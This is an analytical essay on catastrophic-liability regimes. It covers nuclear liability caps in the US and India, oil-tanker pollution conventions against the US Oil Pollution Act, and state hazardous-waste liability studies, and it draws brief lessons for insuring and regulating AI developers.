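| Damage above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | Not fixed |

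The owners pay the retrospective charge only after an accident, in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. No accident has yet used up the first layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced the most claims. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

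Operators of small reactors have smaller financial obligations under this system. The operator of a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of liability insurance and would pay no retrospective charge, because each reactor is below the 100-megawatt threshold. The federal government would pay for damage above the insurance, up to a total of $560 million. Developers therefore have a financial reason to keep each reactor below 100 megawatts, whether or not smaller units are safer.

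### Why owners have a reason to watch one another

Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up both main layers. A company with one reactor would expect to pay about $16,000 a year in retrospective charges for accidents at its own reactor and $1.5 million for those at the other 94. A 2% fall in risk at the other reactors would reduce its expected retrospective charges more than eliminating the risk at its own.

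No single owner would pay for much inspection of other plants, because it would receive only about a ninety-fifth of the savings. If the owners together cut the risk by a tenth, they would save about $14 million a year, which could pay for a joint inspection body. American owners review one another's plants through an institute they founded after Three Mile Island. But the accident itself had given them reasons to do this, so the institute is weak evidence for the effect of the charge.

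Sharing also weakens each owner's incentive to prevent its own accidents, even when the damage is far below the ceiling, unless the other owners or the insurers watch closely. When damage is between $500 million and $15.5 billion, each extra dollar costs the owner of one reactor about a cent. A $15 billion accident would bankrupt such an owner if it had $5 billion in assets and were liable alone, but under the American system it would owe about $153 million.

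### What the ceiling is worth, and whether it lowers care

Critics call the ceiling a subsidy, because owners do not pay for the worst accidents they might cause. The value of that subsidy depends mostly on the chance of such an accident. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster exceeded $90 billion. A $90 billion accident at one American reactor would exceed the ceiling by about $74 billion. The expected value of that uncovered damage varies enormously with the assumed risk:

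| Chance of a $90 billion accident, per reactor per year | Expected damage above the ceiling, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $7.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $740,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $74,000 |

According to the NRC, a single-reactor site pays an average premium of about $1.1 million for its first $500 million of cover. Depending on the assumptions, the subsidy could be several times that premium or a small fraction of it, and there is too little experience to tell which assumptions are right.

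Even a correct figure would not show what owners would pay if Congress removed the ceiling. A company with $20 billion of assets could not pay $90 billion, so bankruptcy would protect it from most of the bill. Congress could also make the industry pay for damage above the present ceiling, since the Act does not specify where that money would come from. But private insurers would charge more than the expected loss to cover such a rare and enormous risk.

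People also disagree about whether the ceiling makes reactors less safe. Shavell's analysis of injurers with limited assets suggests that it would, because the owner ignores damage above the ceiling. The main reply is that regulators set safety standards and can shut down a plant that fails to meet them. An owner also stands to lose the reactor and must carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage on its site. With so much already at stake, a few billion dollars more in liability may add little incentive to prevent accidents.

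This reply depends on a regulator that finds out what the operator knows. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before Fukushima. But Japan sets no ceiling on operators' liability, which makes it an awkward example for opponents of caps. Unlimited liability did not prevent the disaster, and the government still had to intervene financially afterwards.

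The reply also addresses only how carefully reactors are built and run, not how many there are or where they are. Even if regulators made every reactor as safe as it should be, a ceiling would keep part of the remaining risk out of the price of electricity, so investors might build too many reactors or build them too close to cities. Supporters can answer that other power stations also do harm that their owners don't pay for, but that is an argument about energy policy and doesn't show that the ceiling is harmless.

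### India's experiment with supplier liability

India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 departed from the usual channelling rule. It made the operator pay victims, but let the operator recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or materials had caused the accident. *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*, an opinion piece in The South First, says the American nuclear lobby wanted this provision weakened. ThePrint describes the right of recourse as "a big stumbling block" for private companies considering projects in India.

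This reluctance is surprising given how little suppliers could expect to pay. Under the 2010 law, an operator owed at most 15 billion rupees (about $170 million), so a supplier could expect to repay the operator no more than that. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, the expected cost over 60 years would be about $1 million on a reactor sale worth billions. Companies may have feared lawsuits outside the capped system, or a precedent that other countries would copy. Either way, the expected payment is a poor predictor of whether a supplier will enter a market.

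On 20 December 2025, according to Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, the president approved a law that replaced the 2010 Act and ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power. It removes the special right of recourse for defective equipment. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) explains that the government remains liable for the difference between the operator's cap and 300 million special drawing rights. Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025* gives the new caps, which depend on a reactor's thermal power:

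| Thermal power | Operator's cap under the 2010 law | Cap in the 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3,600 MW | 15 billion rupees | 30 billion rupees ($340 million) |
| 1,500 to 3,600 MW | 15 billion | 15 billion ($170 million) |
| 750 to 1,500 MW | 15 billion | 7.5 billion ($85 million) |
| 150 to 750 MW | 15 billion | 3 billion ($34 million) |
| 10 to 150 MW | 15 billion | 1 billion ($11 million) |

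The bill doubled the liability cap for the largest reactors but cut it by half or more for those of 1,500 megawatts or less. Taxpayers therefore bear much of the risk of small reactors, as they do in the United States.

*Back in Play*, from the American think tank CSIS, concludes that American companies can now compete in India. India's government published draft rules for consultation in August 2026, and The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026) reports that the American industry was preparing detailed comments. But the new ceiling may not be secure. Sam's *Parliament's Liability Cap Does Not Bar Courts From Granting Fair Compensation* reports that India's Supreme Court has asked the government whether courts can award victims more than the law allows.

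Supplier liability probably discouraged foreign companies from building reactors in India, but it is hard to tell by how much. The older Atomic Energy Act had also barred private firms from owning plants, and Parliament removed both obstacles at once. If foreign firms now build reactors there, it will be hard to tell which change persuaded them. There is a hint from Britain that liability matters. Marsh, an insurance broker, reports that one aim of Britain joining the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, effective January 2026, was to reduce the risk to American reactor vendors.

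These cases can't show whether a liability rule makes reactors safer, because major accidents are too rare. If each of the 95 American reactors had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a major accident, the chance of 20 years without one would be about 83%. If a new rule halved the risk, that chance would rise to 91%, so 20 years without a major accident would be likely with or without the rule. Tanker spills, which also come under liability caps, are common enough to give a better test.

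### Nuclear law as a template for AI

Some researchers want to apply parts of this system to the companies that develop the most capable AI models. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that governments require major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. As with other compulsory insurance, the plan depends on how well the insurer monitors its customers. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that strict or exclusive liability would suit such an insurer best, and opposes letting a developer insure itself through its own subsidiary.

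Kierans and colleagues take a different idea from Price-Anderson. They suggest that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, and argue that a liability cap can encourage companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself. That is a serious weakness for AI. Congress tied the nuclear ceiling to the insurance available, and insurers have only begun to decide how to treat AI. A ceiling based on what they would cover today might be a tiny fraction of the damage.

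The proposals also have to specify which party corresponds to the plant operator. Nuclear law puts liability on the company that runs the reactor and protects the company that designed it. Copying this rule directly for AI would make the clinic liable and protect the developer, although the developer has more money and more control over the model. Putting all the liability on the developer avoids this, but weakens the clinic's incentive to take care.

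A shared charge might give AI developers a stronger reason to watch one another than it gives reactor operators. If five developers split a $15 billion bill equally, each would pay $3 billion and bear 20 cents of every extra dollar of damage, compared with about one cent for each reactor. But the developers are also direct rivals, and may refuse to show their unreleased models and security measures to a body that their competitors partly own.

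Critics of the comparison point out that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are much less clear than those of a nuclear meltdown. Kierans and colleagues accept this, but think that better classifications of AI risks make nuclear-style safety assessments easier to adapt. That may help with certification, but it helps less with pricing insurance, which requires some idea of how often accidents will happen.

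The single-court rule might help victims of AI more than the ceiling would, but it requires an accident to have a location, and a harmful answer from an AI model may not have a single one. When the place of a nuclear accident is uncertain, claims under the Paris Convention go to the courts of the country where the liable operator's installation is. For AI, the nearest equivalent would usually be the courts of the developer's home country. Victims elsewhere would then have to sue abroad, and some governments give that prospect as one reason for staying out of the nuclear conventions.

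## Oil tankers: American law and the international convention compared

A tanker owner's liability for an oil spill depends on where the oil does its damage, so the rules can change with every voyage, even when the ship and crew stay the same. If a tanker carrying crude oil to Rotterdam runs aground and pollutes Dutch waters, an international convention limits what the owner pays. If the same tanker later pollutes American waters on its way to Houston, the limit is higher, the owner can lose it much more easily, and state law may remove it altogether.

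### The international conventions

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled 117,000 tons of crude oil and polluted the coasts of south-west England and Brittany. Governments responded with the Civil Liability Convention of 1969, which makes the shipowner liable, and the Fund Convention of 1971, which makes companies that receive oil pay for damage above the limit on the owner's liability. *Economic Analysis of Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (Faure and Wang, 2006) reports that delegates in 1969 chose strict liability over fault by 22 votes to 17. The owner escapes liability in a few cases, such as war or a third party's deliberate act, and owes less if the victim was careless.

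The Civil Liability Convention channels liability to the ship's registered owner, much as nuclear law channels it to the plant's operator. Since the 1992 revision, victims have generally been unable to sue the ship's operator or the company that chartered it. The owner must insure any ship that carries more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

The owner's cap rises with the size of the ship. Under the limits in force since November 2003, the owner of a 100,000-ton tanker owes at most about $98 million at 2007 exchange rates. The owner loses this protection only if it caused the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result. Faure and Wang (2008), in *Financial caps for oil pollution damage*, explain that this test makes the cap almost impossible to break. A victim who did break it might gain little, because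 the same misconduct could also void the owner's insurance.

Above the cap, the Fund pays victims up to a limit of its own. Its money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tons of oil a year by sea, in proportion to the amount they receive. A company that hires safe ships pays the same levy per ton as one that hires dangerous ones, so the levy gives it no reason to choose carefully. Large spills have also repeatedly cost more than the owner and the Fund together could pay:

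| Spill | Compensation available ($ millions) | Estimated damage ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| *Aegean Sea*, 1992 | 64 | 115 |
| *Nakhodka*, 1997 | 196 | 216 |
| *Erika*, 1999 | 200 | 450 |
| *Prestige*, 2002 | 200 | 877 |

After the *Prestige* spill, governments created a supplementary fund that raised the total to about $1.1 billion in countries that joined it. Oil receivers finance this fund too, although shipowners' insurers agreed in 2006 to refund half of what it pays. Victims are now much better protected, but the shipowner still pays only part of the cost of a very large spill.

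### The American Act

The United States stayed out of these conventions. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil, and the next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. The main differences appear in a table by Tan (2018), in *Comparison of the Oil Pollution Act 1990 and the Civil Liability Convention*, written for a shipowners' insurer and updated in 2020:

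| | International convention | American Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is strictly liable | Registered owner | Owner, operator and bareboat charterer (a company that hires the ship without a crew) |
| Cap for a 100,000-ton tanker with a double hull | About $98 million | $120 million in 1990, $230 million in 2020 |
| What removes the cap | Intent or knowing recklessness | Gross negligence, breach of a federal safety rule, or failure to report the spill or cooperate |
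| Damage to nature | Reasonable cost of restoration | Wider damages for harm to natural resources, including the cost of assessing it |
| Other laws | Generally excluded | States can add their own liability |

State law makes the American cap even less reliable for tanker owners. At least 21 coastal states had imposed unlimited liability by 1998, according to Jin and Kite-Powell (1999), *On the optimal environmental liability limit for marine oil transport*. They conclude that owners have to expect unlimited liability for most spills in American waters, whatever the federal cap.

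The cap makes no difference to most spills, which involve less than three tons of oil, but it matters for disasters. Jin and Kite-Powell calculate that the Act's original limit for a ship like the *Exxon Valdez* would have been about $129 million. At the average damage they assume, $40,000 per ton spilled, its 36,000 tons of oil would have caused $1.4 billion in damage. An owner protected by the cap would have paid less than a tenth of that.

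### Did spills fall in American waters?

Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, tested whether the Act reduced the number of spills. Both had worked for the US Coast Guard, which enforces the Act. They counted spills from tankers and oil barges in American waters from 1976 to 2004, first those above 10,000 gallons and then those above 1,000.

Their method is a count model, which suits yearly counts of events. It relates the logarithm of the expected number of spills to the amount of oil moved, the number and average size of tankers, and the price of oil. Homan and Steiner added a marker equal to 0 up to 1990 and 1 from 1991, along with the percentage of tankers with double hulls, which put a second wall between the oil and the sea.

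In the yearly model for large spills, the marker's coefficient is −0.993. Since e^−0.993 is about 0.37, the model implies 63% fewer large spills a year after the Act, with the other factors held constant. The statistical margin of error runs from roughly 42% to 76%. The same conversion gives the other figures in this table:

| Spills counted | Data | Reduction after 1990 | Further reduction as double hulls spread? |
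|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 gallons | Yearly | 63% | Yes |
| Above 10,000 gallons | Quarterly | 68% | No clear effect |
| Above 1,000 gallons | Yearly | 45% | Yes |
| Above 1,000 gallons | Quarterly | 52% | Yes |

Double hulls could have a large effect. If the yearly models measure the double-hull share in percentage points, as the size of the coefficients suggests, a ten-point rise is associated with about 17% fewer large spills. But the effect disappears in the quarterly model for large spills, so it is less certain than the drop after 1990.

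Homan and Steiner also estimate that without the Act there would have been 26 large spills in 2004, instead of the five that occurred. This estimate is much less reliable than the 63%, because it extends a relationship based on only 15 yearly observations another 14 years. It also implies that spills would have risen substantially after 1990, although they had generally been falling before the Act.

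The study's main weakness is that the marker picks up any lasting change from around 1991. The *Exxon Valdez* disaster could have frightened oil companies into taking more care even under the old law. The study also has no foreign waters for comparison, and if spills fell just as much in Europe over the same years, the Act may have had little to do with the decline.

The data also fit the question poorly. Homan and Steiner could not get complete figures for the ships that visited the United States, so they used the size and make-up of the world tanker fleet instead. Those figures exclude barges, which the spill counts include. Some of the quarterly data are yearly figures spread over four quarters, so the quarterly models contain less information than a hundred or so independent observations would.

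Even if the Act did reduce spills, liability may not have been the reason. The Act also brought inspections, audits and emergency plans, and the Coast Guard issued more than 30 sets of rules under it. Homan and Steiner's marker measures the combined effect of everything except double hulls. The timing is modest evidence that liability played a part. The new liability applied from August 1990, while the Coast Guard was still drafting important rules in 1992, and those rules could hardly explain an immediate fall in spills unless owners acted on them early. But fear after the *Exxon Valdez* spill would have reduced spills just as quickly. The Act as a whole probably prevented many spills, but these figures can't show how many of them liability prevented.

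### How owners and their insurers responded

Before the Act passed, some owners said they would avoid American ports. *U.S. OIL SPILL LAW TO CAUSE GROWING TANKER PROBLEM* (Price, 1991) reports that Shell, Elf, Petrofina and two large shipping companies barred their tankers from every American port except the Louisiana Offshore Oil Port. MarineLink's *Tanker Owners Alter Practices To Cope With Risks Under Pollution Act* (1991) reports that Shell and other oil companies then refused to carry heavy crude, which is difficult to clean up, to American ports. Other owners stopped calling at ports where they did little business.

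Owners who stayed could reduce their potential losses. Price describes companies dividing their fleets into one-ship corporations, so that victims of a spill could collect only from one ship and its insurance. This could make a large owner nearly judgment-proof without selling any tankers. Other companies transferred ownership of the oil to foreign entities, hoping to make it harder to reach under American law. Exxon's shipping company took a more useful approach and built a database of every federal and state rule, with someone responsible for complying with each.

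Oil & Gas Journal's *TANKER OWNERS COPY WITH OPA, BUT* (1992) describes a study for the Department of Energy that found most owners had kept trading with the United States. There were signs that they were using much better ships there. Most large oil companies were controlling their ships more closely, either by owning them or by inspecting those they hired. Many people in the industry had instead expected careful companies to leave the American trade and careless ones to replace them.

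The study also found some displacement. Some owners would deliver crude only to the Louisiana terminal, or would transfer it to other ships offshore or in the Caribbean. Companies were still restructuring to protect their assets. Conflicting state rules had changed where companies sent their ships more than the federal Act had. The study was written less than two years after the Act passed and gives no measurements of ship quality, so its optimistic conclusions are suggestive at best.

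Most shipowners insure against spills through protection and indemnity clubs, whose members share one another's liabilities. Jin and Kite-Powell report that 17 clubs covered about 95% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs kept insuring American voyages for up to $1 billion, but by mid-1992 the cost of satisfactory pollution cover had at least tripled in two years.

However, the clubs refused to provide the guarantees that the Act required. Owners had to prove they could pay for a spill, and whoever guaranteed the payment would be directly liable to victims, regardless of the insurance policy's terms. Price gives the example of a ship that is insured only for certain ports and spills oil somewhere else. An ordinary insurer could reject the claim, but a guarantor might have to pay. The clubs also worried that more people could claim, and that they could face both federal and state claims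 for the same spill. They added a term to their policies that cancelled an owner's cover if the owner tried to use the club's certificate as a guarantee.

In 1992 it seemed possible that almost no tanker would qualify to enter American waters, because the clubs resisted providing the required guarantees. Specialist companies eventually sold the guarantees instead, while the clubs continued to provide ordinary insurance. Jin and Kite-Powell found no significant fall in tanker supply or oil imports once the rules were in place.

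Insurers also based their charges on where a tanker unloaded. In 1991 the clubs introduced a surcharge of 32 cents per ton on each of a tanker's first ten American trips, or 16 cents if it unloaded only at the Louisiana terminal or another approved offshore area. The owner of a 100,000-ton tanker could save $16,000 on each of those trips by unloading offshore. The reward for a safer hull was much smaller. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a review by an expert committee, found that double-hulled tankers received only token discounts on this insurance from 1992, and that the clubs ended them in February 1996. The clubs did offer discounts for tankers that kept ballast water in separate tanks, so premiums encouraged some precautions.

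### Safer ships everywhere, or worse ships elsewhere?

The American Act could have made tankers safer around the world, because a ship takes its hull and its crew's training wherever it goes. It could also have led owners to send their best ships to the United States and their worst ones to other countries. The National Research Council committee compared the fleets of 1990 and 1994, and the first two rows below give its figures for average age. The third row is calculated from those figures and the committee's ship counts, assuming that every tanker trading to the United States is also in the world total.

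| Average age in years | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers trading to the United States | 11.8 | 10.6 | −1.1 |
| All tankers | 14.1 | 14.7 | +0.7 |
| Tankers not trading to the United States | 15.3 | 17.0 | +1.7 |

The age gap between ships that visited the United States and ships that did not grew from about 3.6 to 6.3 years. This is consistent with displacement, but the committee could not attribute any change in ages or trading patterns to the Act. Shipyards had been delivering many new tankers since 1988, and the United States was importing more oil from Latin America, which changed the sizes of ship it needed. Tankers aged 20 to 24 also carried more oil to the United States, up from 9 million to 34 million tons, which does not fit a simple shift of old ships to other routes. Age is also an imperfect measure of danger. Homan and Steiner cite an earlier study in which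 older tankers were no more prone to accidents than newer ones.

Changes in ownership are just as hard to interpret. Exxon, Fina, Coastal and Phillips gave up their own fleets on American routes between 1990 and 1994, apparently to charter other companies' ships. Oil companies' share of the tonnage on these routes fell from 23% to 17%, although Chevron, Mobil and Conoco expanded their fleets there. If rich companies were shifting the risk to owners with fewer assets, strict liability would have had less effect. But oil companies had been leaving the tanker business for 20 years. People in the industry told the committee that low charter rates and high liability had both contributed, and the committee could not determine which mattered more.

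Tanker hire prices allow a closer comparison, because American voyages can be compared with others in the same period. The committee describes a 1995 study by Tamvakis of 14,000 charters between January 1989 and June 1993. After the Act, tankers bound for the United States earned more than those going elsewhere. For single-hulled ships that could carry 60,000 to 80,000 tons, the difference averaged between 16% and 20%. The committee thought this difference might mainly reflect liability, but the shipbrokers it consulted would not confirm that the difference existed.

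If Tamvakis is right, a tanker owner can charge more for a voyage to Houston than for one to Rotterdam, so American importers pay for American liability. If owners charged one price everywhere, as the drug companies do, buyers in other countries would share the cost. The higher American price also gives owners a reason to stay in the American market, which may help explain why so few left.

Whether the Act protected other coasts depends largely on how far ships specialised by route. Suppose an owner has two 100,000-ton tankers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a $500 million spill. A precaution costing $200,000 a year per ship would remove the risk. The owner would pay for the whole spill in American waters but only $98 million in European ones. If each ship splits its time equally between the American and European routes, its expected liability is $299,000 a year, more than the precaution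 costs, so the owner buys it for both. With one ship kept on each route, the owner protects only the American one, because the European ship's expected liability is just $98,000 a year. Compared with using both ships on both routes, this saves the owner $102,000 a year but exposes Europe to $500,000 a year of expected harm.

Real tankers were probably closer to the first case. More than a third of the world's tankers called at an American port in 1994, but they averaged only three calls each. Many must have spent much of their time on other routes, where their better equipment and training still reduced the risk. Double-hulled tankers also grew from 4% of the world fleet's tonnage in 1990 to 10% in 1994, mostly because of regulation, as the United States persuaded other governments to adopt a requirement similar to its own.

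Most likely, improvements built into ships protected many coasts, and owners also sent some of their older ships away from the United States. A better test would follow individual ships and compare their spill rates in American and foreign waters before and after 1990. It would also need to check whether the ships that stopped visiting the United States had more spills elsewhere.

AI developers have less reason to sort their products in this way, because they can supply their safest model to every country at once, whereas a shipowner cannot send its newest tanker to Houston and Rotterdam at the same time. The tanker comparison fits better where the safeguard is scarce, as with expert staff who review a model's answers.

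### Should the owner's liability have a limit?

Faure and Wang call the convention's cap a historical mistake. Shipping has had liability caps for centuries, mainly to divide risk between shipowners and the merchants whose goods they carried. A merchant could accept a cap in return for cheaper transport and insure the cargo separately, but a fishing village makes no such bargain with a passing tanker. Even so, the delegates in 1969 hardly discussed whether a cap should apply to people who had no contract with the shipowner. They argued about the amount, and after Britain proposed 1,900 francs per ton, the conference settled on 2,000 because it made the arithmetic easier.

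Delegates defended the cap mainly by arguing that insurers could not cover unlimited liability. Faure and Wang reply that a government can limit the insurance an owner must buy without limiting what the owner owes. The owner would then risk its own money above the insured amount. Delegates also saw the cap as fair compensation for strict liability, which was harsher than the fault rule owners were used to. That helps explain why shipping countries accepted the convention, but the victims who bear the uncovered losses received nothing in return.

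Cost is a weak reason for keeping the cap. Faure and Wang cite a 1983 estimate by Smets that another $250 million of compensation per spill would add less than 5.5 cents to the cost of transporting a ton of oil, which the industry could easily afford. Because the added cost is so small, the cap probably does little to make oil artificially cheap. The stronger objection to the cap is that owners may take too little care. Faure and Wang accept that even this effect may be small, because most spills cost less than the cap and safety regulation already does much to prevent them.

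Jin and Kite-Powell offer a different defence of limited liability. If foreign tanker owners had enough market power to act together, they might respond to high liability by sending fewer ships and charging more. Americans could then lose more from expensive oil than they gained from compensation. In the main simulation, the best cap limits owners' payments to about 45% of the average damage. If owners compete, unlimited liability is best in their model. Jin and Kite-Powell think the competitive version is probably more realistic, since tanker supply held up after the Act. They also assume that liability cannot make owners more careful, which leaves out one of the main reasons for imposing it.

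Removing the cap would achieve little if the registered owner were a one-ship company, which could not pay for a very large spill. Faure and Wang quote a 1975 description of the typical registered owner as a "straw man" corporation, often with little control over how the ship operates. They would therefore end channelling as well as the cap, so that victims could also sue the companies that charter the ships and own the oil. Those companies are often richer and can refuse to hire a dangerous ship. Some began inspecting hired tankers much more thoroughly after 1990. The federal Act did not generally make cargo owners liable, but many state laws did.

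## Hazardous waste: American states with strict and fault-based rules

The Oil Pollution Act applied to every American port at once, so researchers could not compare ports under the Act with American ports still under the old rules. State hazardous waste laws do allow a comparison. In 1987, 27 states held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites, and by 1995, 40 did. The others used negligence rules. Location here means the state or region where a plant operates.

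*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) used the differences between states' liability rules to test whether strict liability makes chemical spills less harmful. It is probably the closest study there is to a direct test of strict against fault-based liability across places. The first estimate suggested that injuries more than doubled under strict liability, but the last suggested that they fell by half or more.

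### What the state laws required

Superfund, the federal clean-up law of 1980, lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up a toxic site and charge the polluter, or order the polluter to do the work. Liability is strict. It is also joint and several, meaning any one responsible party may have to pay the whole bill. The federal programme concentrates on the worst sites, so most states passed "mini-Superfund" laws for the rest.

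Under state laws based on negligence, the state agency had to show that the polluter had been careless or reckless, or had intended harm. Courts decided case by case what counted as careless.

The two groups of states differ less than it sounds, because federal law already made firms everywhere strictly liable for the worst sites. A state law could only add to that incentive. The state laws also dealt mainly with cleanup costs. Only about a quarter of the programmes required polluters to compensate victims, usually by paying for drinking water or temporary housing. A firm responding only to these laws would therefore prevent injuries as a by-product of preventing spills.

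### Three estimates of the same effect

Alberini and Austin counted the people injured each year in accidental releases of listed chemicals at plants in every state and the District of Columbia from 1987 to 1995. The average was about 13 per state per year. They could also have measured the quantity of chemicals spilled, but that figure was missing or zero in many of the EPA's records.

Like the tanker study, this study uses a count model. It adjusts for state characteristics such as the numbers of large and small plants, population density and the amount of hazardous waste generated. In the basic version of the model, the coefficient for strict liability is 0.795, meaning that a state with strict liability had about 2.2 times as many injuries as a similar state with a negligence rule.

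In 1987, some insurers told the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, that strict liability weakened the incentive to take care because a careful firm was just as liable as a careless one. These insurers overlooked that a careful firm has fewer accidents to pay for. Other industry representatives told the office that strict liability had made firms more careful.

The two groups of states might also have differed in lasting ways that the model missed, such as how dangerous their main industries were. Alberini and Austin therefore compared each state with itself over time, which removed the effect of traits that never changed. The excess under strict liability shrank to about 40%. This estimate depends on the small number of states that changed their rule during the period. About 14 adopted strict liability after 1987, and a few, including Illinois, repealed it.

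Finally, they modelled each state's decision to adopt strict liability, and the effect turned negative:

| Comparison | Injuries under strict liability, relative to negligence |
|---|---|
| Different states with similar industry and population | 2.2 times as many |
| The same state under different rules | 1.4 times as many |
| Allowing for why states adopted strict liability | 0.4 times as many |

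The last coefficient, −1.005, implies 63% fewer injuries, although Alberini and Austin describe the reduction as about half. The published version of the study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002), concludes that strict liability reduces the frequency and severity of releases. In an intermediate version, Austin and Alberini (2001) state that the reduction appears only if the analysis accounts for why states adopted the rule.

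### Why the sign changes

States with serious spill problems were more likely to adopt strict liability. In the model of adoption, two of the strongest predictors were the number of spills and the number of injuries in the previous year.

Suppose a state with an old chemical industry has 100 injuries a year under a negligence rule, and a neighbour with less industry has 20. The first state then adopts strict liability, which cuts its injuries to 50. A researcher who later compares the two states will find two and a half times as many injuries in the strict liability state, even though the law halved them.

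Comparing a state with itself over time removes this problem only if the state's underlying danger stays the same. Suppose instead that a state has 30 injuries a year, and new plants would raise that number to 90. The legislature responds by adopting strict liability, and injuries rise only to 45. A before-and-after comparison would show a 50% increase in injuries, even though the law halved the number that would have occurred without it.

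To deal with this, Alberini and Austin used instruments, which are facts about a state that affect whether it adopts strict liability but have no other connection with its injuries. An ideal instrument would be a coin toss that helped decide whether each state adopted strict liability. Researchers use the instruments to estimate each state's chance of having strict liability, then check whether injuries were lower where that chance was higher. If the chance depended only on coin tosses, dangerous states would be no more likely than safe ones to have a high chance, so the comparison would be fair.

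The instruments must therefore predict which states adopt strict liability, and they must affect injuries only through the law. The instruments in this study meet the first condition reasonably well. The model of adoption classified over 79% of cases correctly, compared with about 68% for guessing "strict" every time.

The second condition is much more doubtful, because the instruments include the previous year's spills and injuries. A state whose plants leaked last year will probably have leaking plants this year, whatever its law. But this flaw probably doesn't explain the negative result. States with leaking plants would have both a high estimated chance of strict liability and many injuries, which would make strict liability look worse than it was.

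Other instruments could have biased the estimate in the opposite direction. States where many adults had not finished high school were less likely to adopt strict liability. If those states also had more dangerous plants for reasons not included in the model, the estimate would exaggerate the benefit of strict liability. The margin of error is also probably too narrow, because the software could not make the usual correction for using the estimated probability that a state had strict liability instead of its actual law.

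The estimated halving of injuries is hard to believe in any case. Among states with strict liability, injuries fell by only about 2% for each year since adoption. At that rate it would take 34 years to halve them, so a large part of the drop would have to come as soon as the law was adopted. A halving also seems too large for a state law that only supplemented a strict federal one. The study makes a convincing case that the raw comparison between states is misleading. Its evidence that strict liability reduced injuries is weaker, though theory does predict a reduction for firms that can pay damages.

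### Small plants and the Kepone case

Alberini and Austin also tested whether large and small plants mattered equally under both rules:

| Increase in the number of plants | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more plants with fewer than 20 employees | 1.24% more injuries | No clear effect |
| 1% more larger manufacturing plants | No clear effect | 1.73% more injuries |

Their explanation is that large companies under strict liability passed their dangerous work to small ones, which had too little money to pay for an accident. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998), an earlier paper on the number of spills, also found that small firms were responsible for a disproportionate share of spills under strict liability. This held for acids, ammonia and chlorine, but not for a group of industrial solvents.

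The same pattern could appear even if no dangerous work moved. Suppose large plants cause 80 injuries a year and small ones cause 20. Strict liability makes the large firms more careful, which cuts their injuries to 20, but the small firms change nothing because they could not pay damages anyway. Small plants now account for half of all injuries instead of a fifth, so their number matters more in the statistics, even though they are no more dangerous than before and total injuries have fallen from 100 to 40.

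Alberini and Austin's 2002 article does not settle which explanation is right. They suggest that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but add that the number of small firms did not necessarily grow. The data also measure firm size by number of employees, not wealth, and a plant with 15 workers may belong to a very rich company.

In a graduate essay, *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?*, Marchand (2016) offers another explanation. States usually adopted strict liability together with joint and several liability, and by 1995, 34 of the 40 states with strict liability had both. When any responsible party may have to pay the whole bill, the agency has little reason to pursue small firms, and a rich defendant gains nothing by naming another polluter who cannot pay. Small firms might have become careless because nobody sued them. If so, strict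 liability might not have the same side effect under a law that made each polluter pay only its own share.

Companies sometimes hand dangerous work to firms that cannot pay for the consequences. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Allied sold the company raw materials and bought the Kepone it made. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby and irritated the skin and eyes of workers at a neighbouring ice company. Both Allied and Life Sciences illegally discharged Kepone into Virginia's James River.

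In 1975 the EPA decided that the plant had to be torn down, and fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. The company was then worth $32 and never paid. The case shows that a fine can have little effect on a judgment-proof firm. But Allied made the arrangement seven years before Superfund, so it cannot have been a response to the strict clean-up laws that Alberini and Austin studied.

### Small firms in industries with delayed harms

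Companies have an even stronger reason to split off dangerous work if the harm takes decades to appear. A worker who breathes a carcinogen today may fall ill in 20 years, and by then a small employer may have closed. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs that large companies were moving such work into separate firms.

Ringleb and Wiggins used data on American firms from the 1950s to the 1970s, when it became easier for workers to claim compensation for diseases caused by hazardous substances. If companies were splitting off dangerous work to avoid these claims, small corporations should have entered hazardous industries unusually fast after the change. They found this pattern, and estimated that the change in liability had led to roughly 20% more small corporations.

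The study counts new firms, so it cannot show whether workers breathed more carcinogens or whether particular tasks moved from large companies to small ones. Marchand points out that courts were experimenting with joint and several liability at the same time, which may account for some of the new firms. Federal workplace-safety regulation also expanded in the 1970s, so the timing alone is weak evidence of the cause. The 20% figure suggests that the response could be large but does not establish its size.

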